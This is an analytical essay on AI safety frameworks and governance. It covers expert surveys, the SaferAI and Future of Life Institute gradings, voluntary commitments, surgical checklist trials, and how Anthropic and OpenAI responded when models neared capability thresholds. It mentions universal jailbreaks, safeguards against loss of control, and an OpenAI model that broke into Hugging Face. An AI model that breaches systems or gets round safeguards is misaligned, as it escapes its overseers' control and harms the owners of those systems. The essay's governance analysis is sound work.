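*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of people who worked on AI safety and governance. It ran in April and May 2023, a few months before Anthropic published the first framework. Of the 92 experts invited, mostly from AI companies, universities, nonprofits and think tanks, 51 replied. They rated 50 statements about what companies trying to build human-level AI should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

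Every statement had a positive average, and the average across all 50 was 1.39. For seven practices, 98% of respondents agreed, which in a group this small means everyone but one person. They wanted companies to:

- assess risks before deployment;
- test for dangerous capabilities;
- commission outside audits of their models;
- restrict unsafe uses;
- have people attack a model to find its weaknesses;
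- monitor their systems and how people use them;
- review research internally before publishing it.

Support was weaker for practices that involve a company's rivals or slow its progress. About 16% disagreed that companies should avoid sudden jumps in capability, and 15% disagreed that they should scrutinise each other. Notifying other companies had the lowest average score, 0.4.

Company staff agreed more strongly (1.54) than people in civil society (1.36) or academia (1.16). This is encouraging, since company staff know what the work involves. But the researchers chose respondents for their knowledge of safety and governance, so those from companies may have had little say over release dates.

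The survey is good evidence that specialists found these practices sensible, but it is much less useful to a company that can adopt only ten of the fifty. The five most popular practices all averaged between 1.8 and 1.9, and respondents did not have to choose between them or consider their cost. The statements also came from companies' existing or planned practices, published proposals and talks with experts, so most of the ideas already had supporters. The median respondent took 11 minutes, or about 15 seconds per rating. In that time, someone who wants auditors to be able to block a release and someone who would accept a short report can both agree that companies should commission audits, without either saying whether audits work.

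Later surveys covered narrower subjects. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), experts stressed outside scrutiny, early evaluation and transparency. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) had 98 statements on thresholds alone. Participants generally wanted several kinds of threshold, such as one that triggers closer scrutiny and another that pauses development. They also agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds by themselves, but each company still sets the thresholds in its own framework.

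The largest of these studies, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), does more to establish priorities. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer over several rounds and can revise their views. Of the 272 experts recruited, 214 completed all three rounds. They estimated how likely each risk was to cause different levels of harm over five years, including if nobody adds new safeguards. They held AI developers and the bodies that govern AI most responsible for reducing the risks. The estimates may lean towards the views of people who care most about the subject, because only 20% of the 826 people the researchers could track from invitation to completion took part.

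### Grading the documents

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how to manage AI risk, grades what companies promise in twelve written safety frameworks. It scores each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted subjects: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance, meaning who makes and checks decisions. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One or two researchers gave the first scores, and two others reviewed them all.

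Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and the AI company Cohere came last with 8%. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has since replaced.

The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best passage on each criterion from any of the twelve frameworks. This combined framework would score 75% on governance, against a median of 20%. AI companies could appoint risk officers and internal auditors fairly quickly, since banks and nuclear plants have long had them. The combined framework would score only 39% on risk analysis, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out how to analyze AI risks well.

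Three gaps appear in almost every framework:

- Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for kinds of danger they hadn't already listed, and the other three scored at most 10%.
- No company scored as much as 25% on stating how much risk it would accept in terms that outsiders could check.
- The median score for safeguards against losing control of an AI system was 6%, because companies mostly describe research they hope to do.

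Cohere says it leaves self-replicating AI out of its safety plan because studies of the danger are not yet mature and often lack a clear account of how the harm would occur. That is a fair reason not to set an exact threshold, but Cohere could still commit to watching for better evidence.

### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on much more than their frameworks. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The July edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing.

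The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a questionnaire, which five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. Each grader decided how to weight the indicators within an area, and the institute averaged the grades.

The table sets these grades beside SaferAI's scores and the results of a study of promises that companies made to the White House.

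| Company | SaferAI's score for the framework | Index grade for safety frameworks | Index grade overall | White House promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | C+ (2.66) | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C (2.28) | 83% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C (2.01) | 77% (Google) |
| Meta | 21% | C− | D+ (1.32) | 67% |
| Z.ai | No framework | D− | D− (0.88) | Did not sign |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | D− | D− (0.87) | Did not sign |
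| xAI | 16% | D | F (0.65) | Did not sign |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F | F (0.47) | Did not sign |
| Mistral | No framework | F | F (0.33) | Did not sign |

Existential safety was the weakest area. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies failed. In risk assessment, the graders found that no company had run trials on its current flagship model to measure how much the model helps people cause harm. Hardly any had independent experts review their safety tests. Only OpenAI disclosed the timing of outside testing relative to internal use, and its testing finished only after staff had used the model widely for a period.

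Small changes in these grades mean little. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), OpenAI scored 2.31 and got a C+. In July, a drop of 0.03 took it across a grade boundary to a C. The institute had also added two indicators and a new grader by then. xAI's score fell much further, from 1.17 to 0.65, which is harder to attribute to changes in the grading.

Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B− between the two editions, although the company had dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally in February. One grader wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The new version of the framework added detail and outside reviews, which the graders valued. The higher grade alone does not show that Anthropic dropped one of its commitments.

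### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary promises from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. On each question, each of the 16 companies got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

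The companies' average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies scored best on watermarking and other ways of showing where content comes from, with an average of 92%. That average is high partly because companies that don't make audio or image models got those points automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84%.

The companies scored worst on their promise to protect model weights. The study gives the average score as 17% in one place and 23% in another because its text lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, while its results table gives Palantir full marks. Either way, most of the companies had published nothing to show that they were keeping the promise.

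A company can score zero and still have kept its promise, because only one of the eight promises required public reporting. Companies also have good reason not to describe their security in detail. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points for security, so companies can evidently disclose something useful without showing thieves how to get around their security.

Some of the companies believe they have done more than their scores suggest. Meta says it kept its promise to share information by publishing its models' abilities and limitations, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing information that wasn't already public. The White House text doesn't settle which reading is right or specify what evidence would be enough. This vagueness also made scoring difficult. The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of the answers. Since slightly more than half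 of the final answers were "yes", two people guessing at that rate would have agreed about 50% of the time.

The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Signing early may have encouraged companies to do more, but Wang and colleagues think it more likely that the first group was already doing more. They recommend that companies report within six months what they have done about each promise and what they would have done anyway.

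### Promises made in Seoul

Companies agreed in Seoul to publish a framework by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised to assess risks, set thresholds for intolerable danger, and explain what they would do if a model reached one. They pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds.

When the deadline arrived, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) compared what the original sixteen signers had promised with what they had done. It found that most of them, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed to meet every part. According to METR, more frameworks appeared later, and four more companies signed.

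*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) concludes that eight of the twenty signers had broken their promise to publish, including all three Chinese ones. SaferAI names only six: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It does not list IBM or Samsung, which also signed in Seoul, among those six or among the twelve companies whose frameworks it graded.

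Counting published frameworks shows only whether companies have kept the easiest part of the Seoul promise. A company with a two-page framework and vague thresholds is counted as having published one, and nobody can tell from the document whether the company would give up a finished model.

### How far to trust the grades

The graders depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute says it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true. It doesn't grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely publish enough about it. A company could therefore greatly improve its security without raising its grade.

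Scores for written promises can also be a poor guide to what a company does. SaferAI gave xAI 75% for its commitments to tell the public about risks, but xAI had released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a report on a model's abilities and tests) despite having promised to share evaluation results. SaferAI acknowledges the problem, citing this case, but still prefers to grade the text because a framework is supposed to let outsiders judge a company's plans before anything goes wrong.

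The index does consider some conduct. Its graders thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it. The public learns of such cases mainly from journalists and whistleblowers, so a company that nobody has investigated may look better than one with a few well-reported failures.

The choice of criteria also affects the scores. The index's ten indicators for information sharing include whether a company answered the institute's own questionnaire and whether it has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. A company that is open about its risks could still lose credit because it disagrees with a ban.

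SaferAI's criteria favour firm rules that don't depend on what competitors do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, points out that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors use weaker safeguards. SaferAI worries that if each company measures itself against the others, they can all lower their standards together. Both concerns are reasonable, and a low score for a clause about competitors doesn't settle whether a company should have one.

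Graders for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) describe the Chinese companies' habit of deferring to their government as "complete passivity". But the index also notes that China's binding rules on content labels and incident reports make companies there more accountable than Western ones on some indicators. A company that follows a strict law may have less reason to write a voluntary policy.

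A company's exact rank in the middle of the field depends on the grading criteria. Meta scores one point higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's study because Meta's framework describes threats and monitoring more explicitly. Google DeepMind is well ahead of Meta in the index, partly because the index also counts research and testing. Anthropic and OpenAI are near the top in all the gradings, so that result is fairly solid.

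Companies can also write their frameworks to please the graders. SaferAI publishes a suggested improvement for every company on every criterion, and a company could adopt many of them by adding a paragraph. The median company could triple its score by copying its rivals' best passages, without changing how it trains or tests its models. SaferAI also discloses that it helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which then came third with 24%. That high rank may partly reflect SaferAI's advice, though G42's promises of a governance board and annual outside audits may be sincere.

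Writing a safety plan to score well on a rubric isn't always bad. If a company promises an annual audit just to raise its score, its employees and customers can still ask to see the audit. California could also fine the company for breaking the promise.

### What experts want and documents lack

The case for adding something to a framework is strongest when experts have asked for it and graders have found little of it, as with outside checking. Nearly all the experts in the 2023 survey wanted outside audits of models. None of the twelve frameworks scored above 25% for letting outsiders vet the company's tests or help design them, and any outside involvement was usually at the company's discretion.

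Nobody who answered the 2023 survey disagreed that companies should also publish an alignment strategy, which is a plan for keeping very capable AI under control. Three years later, the index's graders judged that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy" for such systems. The companies had published a lot of relevant research, but the graders wanted a credible plan for using it.

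Experts also want people outside the companies to have a say in thresholds, and both gradings criticise thresholds that outsiders can't measure. To act on this without giving up control, a company could publish a proposed threshold with the test and the result that would trigger action, invite criticism for a month, and then say which suggestions it rejected.

The evidence is weaker for some of the governance arrangements that SaferAI recommends. The median company scored zero for having a senior risk officer, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audits. These arrangements are common in other dangerous industries and may well be worth copying. But when Schuett and colleagues asked experts whether AI companies should practise enterprise risk management, the broader discipline that includes them, a quarter answered "I don't know", more than for any other statement.

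All twelve frameworks scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report what they find without interference, although such a promise would take very little effort to write. Anthropic has since made a version of it to the reviewers of its Risk Reports.

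## Controlled trials of checklists and if-then plans outside AI

Experts and graders can say what a safety framework should contain, but not whether writing it down makes anyone safer. Researchers would have to compare teams that use a plan or checklist with similar teams that don't to find out. Nobody has done this at an AI company, but medical researchers have done it with surgical checklists, and psychologists have done it with the if-then plans people make for themselves.

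### Eight hospitals

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The operating team goes through them aloud at three moments: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. Staff confirm, for example, that they have the right patient, that they gave any antibiotics within the past hour, that everyone has introduced themselves by name and role, and that no needle or sponge is missing.

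*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals in places as different as Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania. The study followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and the share who died in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%.

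The researchers compared each hospital only with its own past, so this was not a controlled trial, and anything else that changed during those months could have contributed to the improvement. They kept the study to less than a year to limit this problem. They also found that the improvement didn't depend on whether an observer was in the room, though all the hospitals knew they were taking part in a study.

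It is also unclear how the checklist worked. The researchers tracked six safety measures, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. At one hospital this share was already 94% and didn't change, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. At another, correct use of antibiotics rose from 30% to 96%, and complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. The checklist probably helped the second hospital by improving its use of antibiotics, but the improvement at the first must have come from something else, such as better communication, or from chance. Without the second hospital, the overall complication rate would have fallen from about 10% to 7%.

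### A randomised trial in Norway

Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015), used a stronger design, the stepped-wedge trial. Five surgical specialties in two hospitals began without the checklist, then adopted it one at a time, in random order, at intervals of three or four weeks. Because the specialties started at different times, the researchers could partly separate the effect of the checklist from changes that affected everyone.

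Complications followed 19.9% of the 2,212 operations before a specialty adopted the checklist and 11.5% of the 2,263 operations in which staff used all three parts of it. Staff skipped some or all of the checklist in another 820 operations. A fair comparison must include these, since teams may skip a checklist when a case is urgent or difficult. Including them raises the rate with the checklist to 12.4%.

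These figures imply a complication rate of about 15% in the 820 operations, still well below 19.9%. Partial use may have helped, but some of the overall fall may have had another cause. Orthopaedic surgery, which has far fewer complications than heart and chest surgery, made up a third of the operations before the checklist and more than half of those with full use. When the researchers adjusted for this and other differences, the odds of a complication were still nearly twice as high without the checklist. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

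In a follow-up, *Causal analysis of World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist implementation quality*, Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues (2019) looked for the mechanism in one of the hospitals. They reported that surgical infections fell from 7.4% to 3.6% when staff used the whole checklist. Staff gave antibiotics before the first cut in 63% of operations, up from 55%, and used warming blankets in 42%, up from 35%. These increases are too small to explain the fall in infections. If the extra patients who received each measure had an ordinary risk of infection, preventing every infection among them would have reduced infections by about a sixth, rather than by half.

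*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 25 studies, describes a second randomised trial, with 700 patients at a hospital in India. Deaths and bleeding fell, but the total complication rate did not. Staff knew which patients were in which group and may have carried good habits from one group to the other.

### Ontario makes it compulsory

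Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist soon after the 2009 results. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after they introduced the checklist. They found almost no change in complications and a small fall in deaths that could have been due to chance.

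| | Eight hospitals | Norway | Ontario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Before and after | Random order of adoption | Before and after |
| Operations or patients | 3,733 before, 3,955 after | 2,212 before, 3,083 after | 109,341 before, 106,370 after |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 19.9% to 12.4% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 1.6% to 1.0% (could be chance) | 0.71% to 0.65% (could be chance) |

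The Ontario study found no clear effect, but it was large enough to rule out a halving of deaths like the one seen in the eight hospitals. Its results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise.

### Why the results differ

The leading explanation is that Ontario's hospitals ticked the boxes without really using the checklist. After June 2010 they reported using it in at least 98% of operations. Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, doubted such figures in an editorial published with the study, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Catchpole and Russ (2015) report in *The problem with checklists* that researchers who watch operations typically see less use than hospitals' own audits suggest. At a Dutch hospital that had made the checklist compulsory, staff completed it fully in only 39% of operations.

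At that hospital, the odds of death fell by 77% among patients whose teams completed the checklist and rose by 57% among those whose teams didn't use it. Urbach and colleagues think this apparent benefit of completing the checklist is largely a selection effect. A team rushing to save a dying patient is less likely to finish a checklist, and that patient is more likely to die whether or not the team completes it.

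*Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, a 2019 debate in the BMJ, includes arguments from both sides. Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande, who worked on the eight-hospital study, objected that the Ontario study had counted many low-risk outpatient procedures, such as eye surgery, and had measured the results too soon. Neither objection explains much of the gap between the two studies' results. Among Ontario patients who stayed in hospital, deaths fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, a difference that could be due to chance. The Ontario researchers started counting three months after each hospital adopted the checklist, whereas the eight-hospital study started in the first week.

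Haynes and Gawande are more persuasive when they argue that it matters how hospitals introduce the checklist. In each of the eight hospitals, a local researcher led the work, managers backed it, and the study's leaders visited. Ontario required no team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals reported a special programme or education. In Scotland, a supported national programme that emphasised the checklist coincided with a 39% fall in surgical deaths, with no similar fall among other patients. In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22% in hospitals that completed a voluntary training programme but did not fall in the others.

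David Urbach and Justin Dimick replied in the same debate that hospitals willing to finish such a programme are probably improving anyway. They pointed out that there was no effect on deaths across South Carolina as a whole. They also doubted that the checklist could halve mortality, since modern hospitals already required most of its steps and nobody has shown that any one of them reduces deaths by itself. Haynes and Gawande accepted that motivated teams benefit most, but thought even those teams need a tool.

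Enthusiasm, selection and chance probably explain some of the early success. The Norwegian trial is still fairly good evidence that a checklist can reduce complications when staff use it properly, but Ontario's results are good reason to doubt that a government can get the same benefit by ordering hospitals to report that they use one.

A team that reads every checklist item can still miss an error. In 120 children's operations, the surgeon deliberately misstated one detail, such as the patient's name or the side of the body, during the pause before the first cut. The teams caught only 54% of these errors. Anaesthetists reported most of the caught errors, and trainee doctors and medical students reported hardly any, perhaps because junior staff find it hard to correct a surgeon.

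### Checklists for emergencies

In an emergency, by contrast, a team has to remember steps its members may never have carried out on a real patient. Researchers used 106 simulated crises to test written emergency checklists on 17 operating-room teams from three hospitals. According to NEJM Clinician, the crises included severe allergic reactions, heavy bleeding and air bubbles in the blood. Each team handled a randomly chosen half of its crises with checklists and the rest from memory.

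Teams missed 23% of the critical steps when they worked from memory and 6% when they had the checklists. Every team did better with them. Of the participants, 97% said they would want the team to use the checklist if they were the patient in such a crisis.

Other simulations had similar results. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* cites a study of a simulated surgical ward in which staff omitted 33% of critical steps without written aids and 10% with them. But the participants in these simulations were volunteers who knew that a crisis was coming and had the checklist to hand. *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions* describes a randomised trial that simulated emergencies in primary-care clinics with the clinics' own staff and found no significant benefit. Staff used an adrenaline injector wrongly in 76% of cases, an error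 that a written reminder to inject adrenaline does little to prevent.

People may also forget that the checklist exists. Siddiqui, Ng and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of Critical Event Checklists on Anaesthetist Performance*, note that staff often don't use emergency aids consistently even when they have them. The trials are therefore better evidence for checklists that a team has practised with than for those it has only been given.

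### If-then plans that people make for themselves

Psychologists have studied implementation intentions, which are more like if-then commitments than checklists are. Someone who wants to exercise more might decide, "If it is Tuesday and I have finished work, I will go straight to the pool." The plan ties the action to a moment they will notice, so they don't have to decide again when they are tired.

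In a 2006 meta-analysis, Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 tests of if-then plans and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. This means that the average person with a plan did better than about 74% of people without one, compared with 50% if plans made no difference.

Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer analysed 642 tests of planning in *The when and how of planning* (2024). The effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 standard deviations, depending on the outcome measured. At the lower end, the average planner did better than about 61% of people without a plan. Plans worked better when people put them in if-then form, rehearsed them and were highly motivated to reach the goal.

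An AI company can easily copy the first two conditions by writing a specific plan and having staff rehearse it. For example, it can write "if the model takes over any test network, staff stop training" instead of "we will respond appropriately to cyber risks".

Motivation is a bigger obstacle to applying these trials to AI companies. People in these studies mostly share the plan's goal and fail because they forget, hesitate or get distracted. A company that has promised to delay a dangerous model will remember the promise, but keeping it may cost a lot of money, and the company's leaders may no longer think it was wise. The psychological trials support using if-then plans to act quickly on decisions people still agree with. Companies also want their commitments to hold when people no longer agree with them, and the trials provide little evidence about whether a written plan helps with that.

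### How to write a checklist that people use

Aviation has used checklists for much longer than medicine, and its lists are very short. Catchpole and Russ describe the Airbus A319's 13 normal and emergency checklists, which all fit on one folded sheet. The checklists have seven tasks on average, with no boxes to tick or signatures to add. Each task is written in three words or fewer, and the crew can check it immediately and usually confirm it with one word.

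By contrast, an American checklist for preventing infections from intravenous lines has 18 tasks. Some take hours, and one is to "empower staff", which nobody can confirm they have done as they go through the list.

The same problem affects AI companies. Bowman's checklist, for example, lists goals rather than steps, so a company could use it to plan its work, but staff couldn't use it to determine whether a particular model is ready for release. The invented examples below show how a company could turn some common aims into items that people can check in a meeting.

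| Aim | Item that someone can confirm |
|---|---|
| Test the model thoroughly | The testers used the version that customers will get |
| Bring out its full ability | The testers gave it every tool that customers will have |
| Make the filters robust | The filters are on, and blocked a known attack this morning |
| Protect the weights | Everyone who can copy them is on today's approved list |
| Listen to concerns | The head of testing has stated any objection aloud |

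An item like the third one catches a simple failure that could make months of work on the filters useless, but it doesn't prove that the filters are robust. Catchpole and Russ stress that a checklist should remind skilled people to do something, not explain how to do it.

The timing of a checklist matters as much as its wording. Surgical teams pause to use theirs at points where a mistake is still easy to correct, such as just before the first cut. An AI company could use its checklist just before it starts a training run, gives staff access to a new model, or releases one. If it waits until the launch date is public, any problem it finds will be much harder to deal with.

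One person should read the checklist aloud, and everyone should know who that is. In surgery, a nurse reads out the final items. An AI company might choose someone who doesn't work for the head of the product, because junior staff in the operating room rarely corrected the surgeon.

Checklist writers also have to decide how staff will use each item. Most of the surgical checklist confirms work that staff have already done in their own way. This suits skilled people doing familiar work, but they can fall into the habit of answering "yes" without looking. The emergency checklists tell a team to read each step and do it before reading the next. This is slower, but safer when the steps are unfamiliar and their order matters. An AI company could use a checklist to confirm its work before a release, and a read-then-do checklist to cut off a model that has got into systems it shouldn't be in.

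Designers should then watch people use the checklist. Two teams piloted the emergency checklists in simulation before the larger trial. Both the hospitals in the 2009 study and the Norwegian hospitals adapted the surgical checklist to their own routines. A company can also add an item after a near miss, but it should remove items too. Otherwise a list of seven tasks will soon have forty, and people will stop reading it carefully.

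Catchpole and Russ warn against expecting too much from even a well-written checklist. Aviation also became safer because engineers redesigned aircraft. On the B-17 bomber, pilots easily confused the levers for the flaps and the landing gear, so engineers had to change the levers. For an AI company, software that prevents a training run from starting without monitoring is better than a checklist item to confirm that monitoring is on.

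### What carries over to an AI company

Checklists are good at catching omissions by people who know what to do, and AI companies make such omissions. Anthropic, for example, left basic techniques out of some of its early tests, and the person running a test could check in a minute whether they had used each one. A checklist would have prompted OpenAI to monitor the model that broke into Hugging Face only if the checklist had applied to every model, including those staff thought were harmless.

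Surgeons also know from experience most of what can go wrong, such as infections and lost sponges, so they can put a check on the list for each. A frontier model may fail in a way that nobody has seen, and no item on the list will cover it. A list can still prompt people to look for surprises. For instance, it could have each tester describe the strangest thing the model did, just as the surgical checklist has each member of the team raise concerns.

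AI companies also have far fewer cases to study than hospitals do, so they can't count disasters to find out whether their checklists prevent them. A simple trial needs about 800 operations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in complications from 11% to 7%. If serious AI failures were as common as surgical complications, a company releasing ten models a year would need 160 years to reach the 1,600 releases required for a similar trial.

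AI companies could measure missed steps in simulation instead, as the emergency trial did with only 106 scenarios. A company could give reviewers realistic release files containing planted faults, such as test results from an older version of the model. Half of the reviewers, chosen at random, would have a checklist. The company would learn within weeks whether the checklist helps reviewers notice faults, but not whether managers would delay a real release because of the faults they found.

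The comparison with surgery is weakest when an AI company has to decide whether a test result shows danger. Everyone in an operating room agrees that leaving a sponge inside a patient is bad, and nobody on the team profits from it. People at an AI company may disagree about whether a result shows any danger, and the company may earn more if it decides that there is none. Hospitals had much less reason to ignore their checklist, yet those in Ontario reported near-perfect compliance with no clear benefit to patients. A regulator that asks an AI company only whether it completed its checklist should expect a yes. It would learn more by sending someone to watch the meeting, or by planting an error and seeing whether anyone speaks up.

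## What companies did when a model reached a threshold

Researchers can compare thousands of surgical operations, but very few AI models have come close enough to a written threshold that their developer had to act. Three cases stand out. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. A month later, OpenAI prepared for models that might help novices make biological weapons. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on Astra because it might be able to hack well-protected systems by itself.

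### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

Anthropic's policy in May 2025 required the next level of safeguards if a model had reached a capability threshold. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the policy also required them if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. An unclear test result therefore had the same consequence as a bad one. By contrast, a company that promises to act only on proof of danger can carry on for as long as its tests are unclear.

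The results for Opus 4 were unclear, and Anthropic had not established whether the model needed ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an essay critical of the company, cites a TIME article reporting that evaluators thought Opus 4 might be able to help novices build biological weapons.

*Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic announced its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May. Until then, all its models had run under ASL-2, which meant training them to refuse dangerous requests and protecting their weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 is meant to protect against sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic added classifiers that block dangerous exchanges as they happen, and more powerful classifiers that look for jailbreaks afterwards. It worried most about universal jailbreaks, which can each get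 detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a dangerous field. Some users could use the model without the blocking classifiers.

The safeguards were ready for the release because Anthropic had started preparing them early. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company decided to prepare even though its newest model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3. Anthropic was already discussing hiring for ASL-3 in September 2024, so the preparations took at least eight months.

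Anthropic interpreted the tests, chose the safeguards and decided that those safeguards met the standard. The decision is hard for an outsider to assess because Anthropic's own staff had disagreed about what the security part of the standard required. The commitment was also easier to keep because the new filters covered a narrow subject and Anthropic could release the model as soon as they were on. The case is good evidence that a company will prepare for a threshold it expects to reach, but weak evidence about whether Anthropic would have held back a finished model for months.

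### OpenAI prepares for High biology

OpenAI's models approached its High threshold for biology two months after the company released the second version of its framework. A model reaches this threshold if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats, and the framework requires safeguards before such a model is released. OpenAI had also promised to start work on safeguards as soon as a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision.

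In June 2025, OpenAI announced what it would do as its models neared its High threshold. It later summarised the plan as strengthening safeguards, expanding testing, working with outside experts and adding security controls. The company therefore kept its promise to start early, at least in outline.

OpenAI has taken much longer to find out whether its models really are that dangerous. Fifteen months later, it was still treating its newest model, Astra, as High in biology only as a precaution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safeguards, describes four sets of questions about laboratory work. OpenAI chose in advance a score on each set that would suggest a model had reached High. Astra beat that score on three of the four, though OpenAI thinks two of the sets may have become too easy to be informative.

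One of the three results depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. The test covers practical knowledge that people normally pick up by working in a laboratory. Astra scored 63%, below the 80% trigger, but it refused to answer many of the questions. A refusal can hide what a model knows, so OpenAI also calculates the score with every refusal counted as a correct answer, which gave 90%. OpenAI used this more cautious figure, and says laboratory studies could still change its conclusion.

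OpenAI decides the rating itself, but outsiders have tested some of the safeguards. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra's safeguards refused 83% of the requests it thought they should refuse, up from 66% for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. They allowed 95% of harmless requests, down from 99%. These figures are more useful than a company's statement that its safeguards are sufficient, but they don't show how many dangerous requests are too many to let through.

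### Astra, from warning to release

No OpenAI model had reached a Critical threshold before Astra. If a model could break into many well-protected systems without human help, OpenAI had promised to halt its development until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's framework separately requires extra safeguards during development for models that the company only expects to reach Critical. OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it had not done so when Astra's results came in.

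The table sets what OpenAI did in 2026 beside the closest promise in its framework.

| Date | What OpenAI did | What it had promised |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical; paused work on Astra that fell short of new security controls | Extra safeguards for a model expected to reach Critical; a halt for a model that has reached it |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week training pause; kept its largest planned run on hold; said it needed an approach that went beyond the framework | To update the framework before any model reached Critical |
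| 28 August | Restarted the large run | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical | A judgement based on all the available evidence |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted | Adequate safeguards before release, and a public explanation |

On 7 August, OpenAI announced the conclusion it had reached the night before, after a few days of tests. It moved Astra into isolated test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and encrypted and better protected its weights. Staff had to stop any work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a company slowing a model because of its hacking ability.

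This was a partial pause, since work that met the new controls could continue. It was consistent with what OpenAI had promised for a model that might reach Critical, but fell short of the halt promised for a model that had reached it. Anthropic's 2025 rule would have been stricter, because it required the company to treat a model it could not clear as if the model had crossed the threshold. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to halt Astra's development on 7 August until it had specified Critical safeguards. OpenAI had already designed and installed new safeguards when it confirmed the rating in September, so the promised halt never had to take full effect.

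On 18 August, OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It first presented the pause as part of its response to both Astra's test results and the breach of Hugging Face by another of its models. On 1 September, it described the pause as a response to the breach. The best-known pause of the summer may therefore have had little to do with the Critical threshold.

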